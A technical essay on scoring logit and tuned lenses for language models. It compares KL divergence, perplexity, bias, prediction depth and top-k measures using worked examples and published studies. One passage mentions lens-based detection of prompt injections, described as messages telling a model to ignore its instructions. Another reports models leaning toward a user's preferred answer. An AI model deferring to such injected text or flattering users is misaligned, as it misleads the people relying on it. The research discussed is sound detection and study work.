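The lens can also decode the input to the first layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so decoding the input gives a distribution with nearly all of its probability on the input token. KL(final || layer) was very large at the input, dropped sharply after the first layer, and then declined smoothly. Nostalgebraist had expected the distributions to change gradually from resembling the decoded input to resembling the output, and took this result to mean that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once.

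A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence isn't a distance. It is not symmetric, and it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going by way of B. A layer could therefore be close to both the input and the output even if these are far from each other. An invented case with two tokens shows how:

| Distribution | "of" (input token) | "tea" (next token) |
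|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| After the first layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

KL(final || layer) falls from 13.8 at the input to 0.69 after the first layer. KL is not a distance, so this drop does not mean that the model has covered 95% of the way to its output in one step. The first layer still gives the input token a probability of one half, and KL(input || layer) is also 0.69. The triangle inequality fails as well, since KL(final || layer) + KL(layer || input) = 0.69 + 6.2 ≈ 6.9, which is half of KL(final || input), 13.8.

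Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested measuring every layer against the input instead. Nostalgebraist did so in an addendum and called the earlier picture of a jump followed by smooth convergence misleading. On the new plot, KL(input || layer) still jumps after the first layer, but by far less. The input distribution is almost entirely one token, so this score is close to −log of the probability that a layer gives to the input token. The addendum also plots that token's rank, which worsens quickly but often stays in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. How well a token is preserved depends on context. For example, three commas in the same passage have very different curves. The first "plasma" is preserved strikingly well. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later ones can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" don't fit this explanation.

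Forward KL was bound to exaggerate the first step. The decoded input assigns almost no probability to the tokens that are likely under the model, so the first layer could lower the score a great deal just by spreading probability out. Another commenter pointed out that a large improvement is also to be expected because the embedding can only predict the next word from a single word, while the first layer brings in the whole context. The plots therefore support an abrupt change in what the lens decodes after the first layer, but they don't show that GPT-2 has lost the input, and it could hardly copy "plasma" at the end if it had.

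### One position can decide an average

In the KL plots, nostalgebraist capped the colour scale at 30 to keep smaller differences visible. The highest values of KL(final || layer) were much greater. A lens that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability never scores above log 50,257, which is 10.8 nats or 15.6 bits, so a score of 30 is far worse than that of a uniform distribution. If the unit is nats, a lens scores 30 when the model puts all its probability on one token and the lens gives that token a probability of about one in ten trillion.

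A single very large KL value is only one dark cell on a grid, but it can outweigh all the other values in an average. Suppose lens A has a KL of 0.1 at 99 positions and 30 at one, while lens B has 0.3 at all 100. Lens A has the higher mean KL (0.399 versus 0.3), even though its KL is lower at 99 of the 100 positions.

| Summary | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| Mean with values capped at 10 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
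| Median | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 95th percentile | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 30 | 0.3 |
| Positions with the lower KL | 99 | 1 |

Lens A has the worse mean even though it is better at 99% of positions. Capping the values, as the colour scale does, gives lens A the better mean if the cap is below 20.1, so a researcher who clips extreme values should report the cap.

Estimating the mean accurately also takes a large sample. If one position in a hundred behaves like lens A's bad one, a random sample of 100 positions has a 37% chance of missing them all, in which case lens A averages 0.1. Reducing the standard error of its mean to 0.03, about a third of the gap between the lenses, takes roughly 10,000 positions. A few dozen prompts are not enough for this, but Belrose and colleagues used 16.4 million tokens, which is more than enough.

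Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found an extreme real case in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They removed the normalization steps from the largest GPT-2, fine-tuned it to compensate, and then measured cross-entropy on 10.2 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. These cross-entropy scores compare whole models with text, but the averaging works the same way as for a lens.

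| Text cross-entropy on The Pile | Original GPT-2 XL | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.44 | 130.22 |
| Median | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Top of the 95% range | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Top of the 99.9% range | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The altered model is useless judged by the mean, but only slightly worse than the original by every other row. At most one token in a thousand lies outside the 99.9% range, so the tokens that inflate the mean must average more than 100,000 nats each. Baroni and colleagues attribute these outliers to a very small number of sequences on which the model is highly overconfident. When they left out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters, the means were 2.37 and 2.40. A logit lens keeps the final normalization, which limits how large its logits can get, so its outliers should be much smaller.

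Milder outliers can still change the order. A Hugging Face post, *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, lists KL figures for compressed copies of one of Meta's models. Three of the copies are enough to show the problem:

| KL summary | 34.34 GB copy | 35.4 GB copy | 44 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.361 | 0.376 | 0.217 |
| Median | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.067 |
| 99th percentile | 3.237 | 3.560 | 2.108 |
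| 99.9th percentile | 6.693 | 6.995 | 11.729 |
| Maximum | 17.597 | 21.264 | 24.180 |

The 34.34 GB copy has a better mean but a worse median than the 35.4 GB copy. The 44 GB copy is clearly the best up to the 99th percentile and clearly the worst beyond it. The maximum is the least useful row for choosing between the copies, because it depends on a single token and testing more text can only raise it.

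Whether the mean or the median is the better summary depends on what the score is for. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained four small students on children's stories to match either the teacher's full distribution or only its top 40, 15 or 5 tokens. As the number of tokens fell, the mean text cross-entropy rose from 1.489 to 1.708 and the median fell from 0.632 to 0.525, so the two summaries ranked the students in opposite orders. A language model that judged the students' stories agreed with the median in rating the top-5 student highest. But giving almost no probability to an unusual word may matter much less to someone reading a model's stories than to someone using a lens to find out what the model was about to output.

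The mean and median don't always conflict. Among 18 checkpoints that differed only in size, learning rate and training time, they agreed on 96% of pairs. Among 15 checkpoints from the distillation experiment, they agreed on 51%, which is about chance. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting a few percentiles next to the mean, which takes almost no extra effort and shows whether the mean and median conflict.

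Infinite values are harder to handle, because a single one makes the mean infinite. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) used the logit lens on sentence pairs such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". At each layer they computed the KL between the two sentences' distributions, rather than between a layer's distribution and the model's output. On GPT-2 Small they could analyse the raw values. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, some values in the final layers were not finite, despite smoothing, because one distribution had nearly all its probability on one token.

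They switched to ranking the KL values from smallest to largest and dropped the ones that weren't finite. This made their result more cautious, since they were arguing that the divergence grows in late layers and the dropped values were the most extreme. When comparing lenses, though, the same rule would improve a lens's score by removing its worst positions. If the KL at lens A's bad position were infinite and a researcher dropped it, lens A would average 0.1 and win. Keeping such positions and ranking them last avoids this, and the median remains usable as long as fewer than half the values are infinite.

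### A later comparison on the same model

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, also tested the largest GPT-2, using 330 English idioms, each missing its last word. They decoded every layer with the logit lens and plotted medians, quartiles and outliers for several measures, including the negative log of the probability that the lens gives to the model's final top token and the same quantity for the idiom's true last word. They also plotted KL to the final output and a cosine similarity between hidden states and token vectors.

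The measures show the same overall trend. The median loss on the true word falls at almost every layer, even for idioms the model gets wrong, and the cosine similarity rises. The timing looks different when measured by the top guess. For "pie in the", the lens's top guess is "midst" at most layers from 10 to 22, then mainly "mouth" and later "pie". It becomes "sky" only at layer 38, although the model's final probability for "sky" is above 99%. For "never", the top guess is "theless" from layers 8 to 42, and the correct "mind" ranks first only at the last layer.

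These examples come from a table of the ten most and least certain predictions, so they may not be typical. A median over 330 idioms would also fall smoothly if each idiom's prediction switched abruptly at a different layer. The smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that individual predictions develop gradually, and nostalgebraist's grids, which don't average, are a better check.

At the last layer, KL to the final output is zero for every idiom, because the lens there returns the output itself. The loss on the final top token, however, stays above zero wherever the model is uncertain, averaging 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for wrong ones. Brothers and colleagues wanted this property because they were looking for signs of uncertainty, and the loss separated right from wrong answers well. As a score for lenses, it would favour overconfidence. In the five-token example, an exact copy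 of the model gets −log 0.50 = 0.69, while the peaked lens, which gives "tea" far too much probability, gets a better score of −log 0.80 = 0.22.

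## The tuned lens: KL to the output, perplexity on text, and bias

The logit lens worked better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, three later families of open models on which it often failed. On one passage, it gave no interpretable guesses before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 to fix these failures. They tested it in several ways, but mainly reported a different score from the one they trained it on.

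### Trained on KL, compared by perplexity

The training loss is forward KL, KL(p || q), averaged over positions. Every layer's map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a copy of the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65.5 million in total.

Belrose and colleagues computed perplexity, the exponential of the average −log q for the token that comes next, on 16.4 million tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its scores varied less from one model to another. On BLOOM 560M, it had lower perplexity whether or not the lens included the model's last layer. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) also found lower perplexity for the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that carry forward a compressed summary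 of the text instead of attending to every earlier token.

Perplexity doesn't show why a lens scores badly. In Mamba, which like GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, the logit lens has very high perplexity at early layers because it returns the input token there. That readout correctly identifies the input token, but it can score as badly as noise when judged as a prediction of the next token.

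The tuned lens was almost certain to have a lower forward KL than the logit lens, because training moves away from the logit lens only where this reduces the loss, and 65.5 million tokens probably leave little room for overfitting. Although text cross-entropy is a different score, it usually stays close to the training loss on ordinary text, as the next part derives. The perplexity results therefore show that an affine map can correct much of the mismatch between a middle layer and the unembedding, and roughly how much. They are weaker evidence that the tuned lens shows what the layer is computing, because a lens that derived the answer from cues the model does not use would also score well.

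Comparing the tuned lens with simpler corrections would help. One is to multiply all logits by a single number per layer, which can reduce KL a lot, as it did for the flat lens. Another is to add the constant vector b_ℓ without the matrix, a version Belrose and colleagues define as a step toward their full formula.

One experiment in the tuned lens paper did compare lenses by KL to the final output. It applied two lenses to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. One lens was trained on Vicuna and the other on LLaMA, and both were much better than the logit lens. On general web text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna lens, and on chat conversations the two did not differ significantly. The unit makes the difference look small. If a token averages four bytes, the difference is 0.83 nats per token, more than three times the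 forward KL of the peaked lens in the five-token example.

### When a lens predicts the text better than the model

Suppose the next token in the text follows a distribution r. The expected text cross-entropy of a lens is −Σ r_v log q_v, which equals H(r) + KL(r || q). For the model it is H(r) + KL(r || p). The entropy of r cancels in the difference:

lens's text cross-entropy − model's text cross-entropy = KL(r || q) − KL(r || p)

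If the text follows the model's distribution exactly, r equals p, so the last term is zero and the difference is the forward KL. Otherwise the difference can be negative, because a lens can disagree with the model and still predict the text better than the model does.

In the five-token example, let r be the flat lens's distribution, so that people pouring a cup of something choose soup 10% of the time instead of 1%. Then KL(r || q) is zero for the flat lens, and KL(r || p) is 0.287, the same as the lens's reverse KL from earlier. The flat lens therefore scores 0.287 nats better than the model on this text, and its perplexity is 25% lower, even though its forward KL is still 0.191.

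| | Forward KL | Perplexity if the text follows the model | Perplexity if the text follows the flat lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lens | 0.191 | 3.89 | 4.68 |
| Swapped lens | 0.036 | 3.33 | 6.23 |
| Peaked lens | 0.254 | 4.14 | 13.23 |
| The model itself | 0 | 3.21 | 6.24 |

The middle column has the same order as forward KL, but in the last column the flat lens ranks ahead of the swapped lens. The swapped lens even scores slightly better than the model, because the ratio of coffee to tea in this text is higher than the model predicts.

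It is possible to work out when such reversals happen. For two lenses q₁ and q₂, the gap in text cross-entropy is Σ r_v log(q₂,v / q₁,v), and the gap in forward KL is the same sum with p in place of r. The two gaps therefore differ by

Σ_v (r_v − p_v) log(q₂,v / q₁,v)

The first factor is the model's error, and the second is the disagreement between the lenses. The lenses' ranking changes only if the errors are concentrated on tokens where the lenses disagree. On ordinary text, a well-trained model's errors are unlikely to outweigh a gap as large as the one between the logit and tuned lenses at early layers, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two lenses of similar quality.

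A text also has only one token at each position, which adds sampling noise. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error would be below 0.001 nats over 16.4 million independent tokens, but 0.17 nats over 300. Scoring both lenses on the same tokens cancels part of this noise. Forward KL has none of it because it uses all of p at each position, though the result still varies with the choice of positions.

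### Misleading prompts

When a prompt misleads a real model, its final output can be less accurate than the predictions decoded from its early layers. Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several worked examples, some with wrong answers, and decoded the layers with the logit lens. The wrong examples often reduced accuracy less at earlier layers than at the final output. The logit lens didn't work for this on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where it has high perplexity. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo and found the same pattern. On SICK, which tests how the meanings of two sentences relate, accuracy after wrong examples peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to the level of random guessing at the last layer.

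Scoring a lens by agreement with the final output penalizes it whenever it decodes a correct answer from an early layer and the model later abandons that answer. The lens never saw the correct answers in training, so it can't have learned them there. It learned its maps from ordinary text, so on a misleading prompt it shows the output that such a state would usually lead to. This may be why it does not anticipate the change in the later layers.

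### Scoring against a known source

Ordinary text gives samples from r but not r itself. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, avoided this problem by generating the text with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a small random process that moves between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, all with known probabilities. With these probabilities, one can calculate the best possible prediction of the next token from the tokens so far.

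They used 40 such sources, each with an alphabet of two or three letters, and gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters. The models learned the pattern from the prompt alone. KL(source || output) fell quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, then levelled off above zero.

Balcells and colleagues then trained two sets of tuned lenses, the first to match the source distribution. In most combinations of model and source, these lenses came closer to the source than the model's own output did. Lenses trained on shuffled or random targets did much worse. The researchers caution that a lens trained to match the source may find information that the model doesn't use. Its scores may also be somewhat optimistic, because the training set has about 10,000 positions, while the matrix for one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six models, has 16.8 million entries. The test positions also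 come from the same sequences as the training positions and often lie next to them, where the source is likely to be in the same hidden state.

The second set of lenses was trained to match the model's output, as in the original method, and the source was used only for scoring. Early and middle layers again came closer to the source than the final output did. Balcells and colleagues conclude that a nearly optimal prediction is already readable at these layers and that later layers move the output slightly away from it, perhaps because behavior learned in pretraining takes over. They argue that the lens cannot contain information about the source because its training did not use the source.

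But a lens can get closer to the source by averaging out the model's errors. Suppose the source gives two letters equal probability at every step, while the model's probability for the first letter alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 because of something that happens only in late layers. Early layers carry no information about the alternation, so the forward KL loss trains a lens there to output the average, 0.5. The lens's KL from the source is then zero, and the model's is 0.020 nats. The later layers did make the prediction worse, but this doesn't show that the early layer held a prediction, since a lens that ignored its input would get the same score.

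The real sources are more complicated than this, and a lens must use the context to predict them well. The conclusion also has some independent support, since the layers with the lowest KL tend to be the ones where a separate linear probe best recovers the probabilities of the source's hidden states. Averaging could still account for part of the lens's advantage over the output, and KL to the source does not measure how much.

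### Bias: comparing the averages

KL and perplexity compare the lens with its reference at each position and then average the scores. Belrose and colleagues also did this in the other order. They averaged the model's probability for each token over the whole dataset, giving a distribution p̄, and did the same for the lens, giving q̄. They defined the lens's bias as

bias = KL(p̄ || q̄)

The logit lens has a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even when the lens includes the model's last layer. KL is an average log-ratio, so 4 to 5 bits means the lens gives tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens.

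Belrose and colleagues consider bias a problem for anyone who interprets a lens's outputs as a belief that develops from layer to layer. A rational belief shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If the logit lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, someone who knows this can bet on "the" at the lens's odds and make money on average.

KL is a convex function of the two distributions it compares, so averaging the distributions over positions before comparing them can't raise it. The bias is therefore a lower bound on the average forward KL over the same positions. A lens with a bias of 4 to 5 bits must have an average forward KL of at least 2.8 to 3.5 nats. A small bias doesn't guarantee a small average KL, as an invented case with two positions and two tokens shows. The model gives "tea" a probability of 0.90 at the first position and 0.10 at the second, and gives "soup"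 the remaining probability at each.

| Lens | "tea" at position 1 | "tea" at position 2 | Average | Bias (nats) | Average forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Reversed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.758 |
| Slightly high on "tea" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.011 | 0.029 |

The constant lens ignores the context, and the reversed lens ranks the wrong token first every time, yet neither has any bias. The third lens is the only biased one and by far the closest to the model. Unlike bias, per-position KL measures whether the lens gives each token its probability in the right places. The Pythia comparison shows the same limitation of bias, since the small model predicts individual tokens much worse than the large one, but the two use almost the same tokens overall.

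Bias is still useful for diagnosis, because it identifies a kind of error that one could fix without looking at the context. It is less useful as independent evidence for the tuned lens, because the training loss already reduces it. The gradient of forward KL with respect to a token's logit is q_k − p_k. If one ignores the normalization step, changing the constant b_ℓ shifts each token's logit by the same amount at every position, so at the optimum

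Σ_k (q̄_k − p̄_k) W_U[k] = 0

where W_U[k] is the row of the unembedding matrix for token k. An unbiased lens satisfies this equation. The equation doesn't force the bias to zero, since it contains only one condition for each number in the hidden state and the vocabulary is much larger. But it excludes any bias that a small change in the constant could reduce.

### A training loss in the other direction

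A lens trained on reverse KL does not tend towards the right averages. Suppose an early layer can't distinguish two contexts, so the lens must give the same distribution in both. The ordinary average of the model's two distributions minimizes forward KL, while their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one, minimizes reverse KL.

| Token | Model, context 1 | Model, context 2 | Best under forward KL | Best under reverse KL |
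|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| coffee | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| water | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.322 |

The model never gives "water" more than 9%, but the lens trained on reverse KL gives it 32%, because "water" is the only token to which the model assigns a non-negligible probability in every context. Someone reading this lens might conclude that "water" was a serious candidate at the early layer.

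The loss in *L3* (Tseng and De Sa, 2026) may be a real case. *L3* introduces layers that contain large tables of learned vectors, from which the model retrieves a set for each token. A 2.6-billion-parameter model had two such layers, after its 4th and 16th ordinary layers. Under a lens trained on the final output, KL to that output dropped sharply after both, while in a standard model it fell smoothly. Tseng and De Sa interpret the drops as a sign that the tables store information that other layers would otherwise have to recompute.

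Their appendix gives the training loss as KL(lens || model), which is reverse KL, although they say the method follows the general philosophy of the tuned lens. The paper includes code for the new layers but not for the lens, so the formula could describe the loss they used or be a notation error. Such an error is easy to make because PyTorch's standard function computes forward KL when given the lens first and the model second, the opposite of the written order.

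Their lens also replaces the affine map with a new normalization and a new unembedding for every layer. With a vocabulary of 180,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, each unembedding has about 369 million entries, compared with 4.2 million for an affine map. Training consisted of 500 passes over 4.2 million tokens, which makes overfitting a more serious concern. Belrose and colleagues found that training new unembeddings took considerably more steps and often ended with worse perplexity. The KL values in *L3* therefore shouldn't be compared with those of an ordinary tuned lens. The contrast between sharp drops and a smooth decline comes from one method applied to two models, so it probably doesn't depend on the direction of the loss.

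### How much rare tokens should count

A lens could score well on text without relying on the same information as the model. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changes the tuned lens's output, as measured by KL. They then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

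Two outputs can change by the same amount in different ways, so a second test compared the changes token by token. The researchers replaced part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another text, and recorded how the log-probability of every token changed in the lens and in the model. To compare two distributions, they used the weighted Aitchison inner product:

⟨p₁, p₂⟩_w = Σ_v w_v log(p₁,v / g_w(p₁)) log(p₂,v / g_w(p₂))

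Here g_w is a geometric mean with weights w, and the weights are the model's final probabilities before the alteration. Dividing by g_w subtracts the weighted average from the log-probabilities. Write s_v for the change in token v's log-probability under the lens and t_v for the change under the model. The inner product of the two changes is then

Σ_v w_v (s_v − s̄)(t_v − t̄)

with s̄ and t̄ as the weighted averages. This is a weighted covariance. Belrose and colleagues divide it by the lengths of the two changes, which turns it into a weighted correlation between −1 and 1.

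They chose the weights to reduce the influence of rare tokens. Without weights, each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would count equally, and the few that have any real chance of coming next would make almost no difference. The effect already appears with five tokens:

| Token | Weight | Change under the lens | Change under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
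| coffee | 0.30 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| water | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 0.04 | −1 | +1 |
| soup | 0.01 | +2 | −2 |

The lens and the model change in the same direction on tokens that hold 95% of the probability, and in opposite directions on the other two tokens. The weighted correlation is 0.60, and the unweighted correlation is −0.69.

The weights also come from the output before the alteration, so a token that the alteration makes likely can still get little weight. Suppose an alteration raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.50 and halves all the others. This new top token adds only about as much to the weighted variance as random changes of 9% in the probabilities of the common tokens. A lens could therefore fail to show the new token with little effect on its score. Weighting by the average of the outputs before and after the alteration would be one way to avoid this.

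In Pythia 160M, the correlation rose towards later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, the altered directions were chosen separately for each lens, as those with the most influence on it, so the difference may come from the readout, the choice of directions, or both.

For some uses, rare tokens are the ones that matter. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for three chat models on general web text, using forward KL, and then compared just two tokens. The first was the model's answer to a neutral question, and the second was its answer when the prompt mentioned that the user or a Stanford professor preferred that option. The score is the first token's logit minus the second's, which equals the log of the ratio between their probabilities. By this score, the models'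 leaning towards the suggested answer could change while they wrote out their reasoning.

Forward KL barely constrains the ratio between two unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives the neutral answer a probability of 0.001 and the suggested one 0.0005, and the lens swaps these numbers. The logit difference changes from 0.69 to −0.69, so the lens wrongly shows the model favoring the user's suggestion, but the forward KL is only 0.00035 nats. Answer letters are unlikely at most positions in web text, and may also be unlikely when a model is about to begin a sentence of reasoning.

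Feng and colleagues also found that the logit difference stays near zero in the early and middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B on neutral prompts, and describe the model as neutral there. The same curve could appear if the lens couldn't separate the two answers at those layers, so a low training loss isn't enough to validate the logit difference. A more direct test would check how well the lens predicts the model's final logit difference on similar questions outside the lens's training data.

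### Prediction depth

A last measure, prediction depth, is the number of layers a model needs before its top answer stops changing. If the top answers at five successive layers are "tea", "tea", "tea", "coffee" and "tea", the prediction settles only at the fifth layer, even if "coffee" was ahead by a tiny margin. Because the measure uses only the top answer, multiplying the logits by a positive constant has no effect on it, but a near-tie can change it a lot.

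Belrose and colleagues reasoned that questions a model learns late in training should also need more layers. For Pythia 12B, they used 143 training checkpoints to find the step at which the model's answer to each question became fixed. They computed the rank correlation between this step and the prediction depth under each lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
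| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |

The tuned lens has the higher correlation on eight tasks and the logit lens on three (MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande). This result is much less uniform than the one for perplexity. If each task were a coin toss, the tuned lens would win at least eight of eleven about 11% of the time. The average correlation is 0.49 for the tuned lens and 0.32 for the logit lens, but QQP and QNLI account for about three quarters of that gap. Without them, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44.

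Bias might explain the negative correlations on those two tasks, which both have only two possible answers. If a lens favours "yes" at every layer until the last few, questions that the model finally answers "yes" will seem to settle early, and those it answers "no" will seem to settle late. The depth then depends mostly on the answer and is a poor measure of difficulty. Even a high correlation is only indirect evidence for a lens, because we have to assume that what is hard to learn in training also takes more layers to compute.

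The tuned lens's advantage was also uneven when Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to detect prompt injections, messages that tell a model to ignore its instructions. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer and applied two standard outlier-detection methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the tuned lens scored close to 1 on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens was worse on most. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the logit lens did better with both methods, scoring 0.75 and 0.70 against the tuned lens's 0.62 and 0.64. A baseline that used only the middle layer's hidden states, without a lens, did worse than the tuned lens on just one task.

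## Linear shortcuts and protein models: agreement on the top k tokens

While Belrose and colleagues were developing the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) corrected the logit lens with less computation and scored the result by its top guess. In *Jump to Conclusions*, they used linear regression to find, for each layer, the matrix that best turns a hidden state into the final hidden state at the same position. They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, taking one random position from each, and tested them on 3,000 more. They used the largest GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that fills in a masked word from the text on both sides of it.

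The regression minimizes the squared distance to the final hidden state, regardless of which token ranks first. Better agreement on tokens was therefore less predictable from the training objective than the tuned lens's lower KL, because the tuned lens is trained to minimize KL.

### Precision@k and surprisal

Yom Din and colleagues used two scores, both averaged over positions. Precision@k is the share of positions at which the lens's top token is among the model's k most probable tokens. Surprisal is how improbable that token is under the model:

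surprisal = −log p(lens's top token)

In GPT-2, the linear map beat the logit lens on both scores at every layer, and its lead in precision@1 was more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44 of 48. At the early layers, the map's precision depended heavily on k:

| k | Precision@k of the linear map, early layers of GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28–45% |
| 5 | 52–74% |
| 10 | 62–82% |

Yom Din and colleagues conclude that early layers often approximate the final prediction accurately. This fairly describes the last row, but in the first row the map picks the wrong token at most positions. All three rows come from the same readouts, so a precision score means little without the value of k.

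In the first ten layers of BERT, the linear map's precision ranged from 8% to 52% depending on the layer and k, while the logit lens stayed near zero for every k. An example from Yom Din and colleagues shows what precision can miss. The sentence is "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a masked word. BERT's final top five are September, November, December, August and July. At layer 12, the linear map's top five are 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006 and 2007, while the logit lens's top three are "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". Precision@5 is zero for both. Surprisal would probably distinguish them, since BERT presumably gives "2009" a much higher probability than "cyclist". Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand how many of the top five guesses fit the sentence. Across 50 sentences and all layers, 85.4% of the linear map's guesses fit, compared with 52.8% of the logit lens's.

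A token with a probability above 1/(k+1) must be among the model's top k, because otherwise k+1 tokens would each have at least that probability and the total would exceed one. A surprisal below log(k+1), which is 1.79 nats for k = 5, therefore guarantees success on precision@k. The reverse doesn't hold, and surprisal describes the following two cases better. If the model gives "York" 0.99 after "New", with "Jersey" second at 0.001, a lens with "Jersey" on top passes precision@5 with a surprisal of 6.9. If the model spreads its probability almost evenly over 20 words and the lens picks the one in 20th place, the lens fails precision@5, but its surprisal is 3.0, practically the same as that of an exact copy of the model.

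Neither score uses the lens's own probabilities. In the five-token example, the flat and peaked lenses both put "tea" first, so both have a surprisal of 0.69, as does an exact copy. No lens can go lower, because the model's top token is by definition the one with the highest p. Unlike the loss that Brothers and colleagues used, surprisal therefore doesn't reward overconfidence. The lowest possible surprisal varies from text to text, however, so it helps to subtract it:

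excess surprisal = log(p of the model's top token / p of the lens's top token)

The excess is zero wherever the top tokens agree and close to zero where the lens picks the other side of a near-tie.

*Patchscopes* (2024) later used the same two scores, precision@1 and surprisal, to compare the logit and tuned lenses with a new lens, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt built so that the model repeats a token. The tuned lens was slightly ahead in the first ten layers, but the new lens did best in every model from layer 10 upwards. Both scores are based only on the top token, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between scores from different families would be.

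### Stopping early

A lens can save computation by letting the model stop at an intermediate layer and output the lens's top token. Precision@1, or top-1 agreement, is the natural score for this use because it measures how often the shortcut leaves the output unchanged.

Yom Din and colleagues tested early exit on a 24-layer GPT-2. The model stopped once the gap between the lens's two highest probabilities passed a threshold, which they varied. At 95% agreement with the full model, the linear map saved about 3.3 layers and the logit lens about 1.4. That difference of under two layers looks much less impressive than a 20-point lead in precision. At a 95% target, most of the stopping has to happen in late layers, where the lenses are already similar. The stopping rule also uses the lens's probabilities, so this experiment tests the lens's confidence, which precision at a fixed layer doesn't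 measure.

### Five ways to compare top tokens

Precision@k is easy to confuse with the other measures in this family:

| Measure | What it records at one position |
|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | Whether the lens and the model have the same top token |
| Precision@k | Whether the lens's top token is among the model's top k |
| Top-k inclusion | Whether the model's top token is among the lens's top k |
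| Top-k overlap | The fraction of the model's top k that is also in the lens's top k |
| Top-p presence | Whether the model's output token is in the smallest set of tokens to which the lens gives a total probability of at least p |

The first four are identical for k = 1 but can differ for larger k, as four lenses on the tea example show. Each lens is named after its two most probable tokens, and the coffee–tea lens is the swapped lens from before.

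| Token | Model | Coffee–tea | Coffee–soup | Soup–tea | Tea–soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| water | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| milk | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| soup | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.045 |

If the model outputs its top token, "tea", the scores are:

| Score | Coffee–tea | Coffee–soup | Soup–tea | Tea–soup |
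|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | no | no | no | yes |
| Precision@2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Top-2 inclusion | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top-p presence, p = 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Surprisal | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 0.036 | 0.594 | 0.495 | 1.047 |

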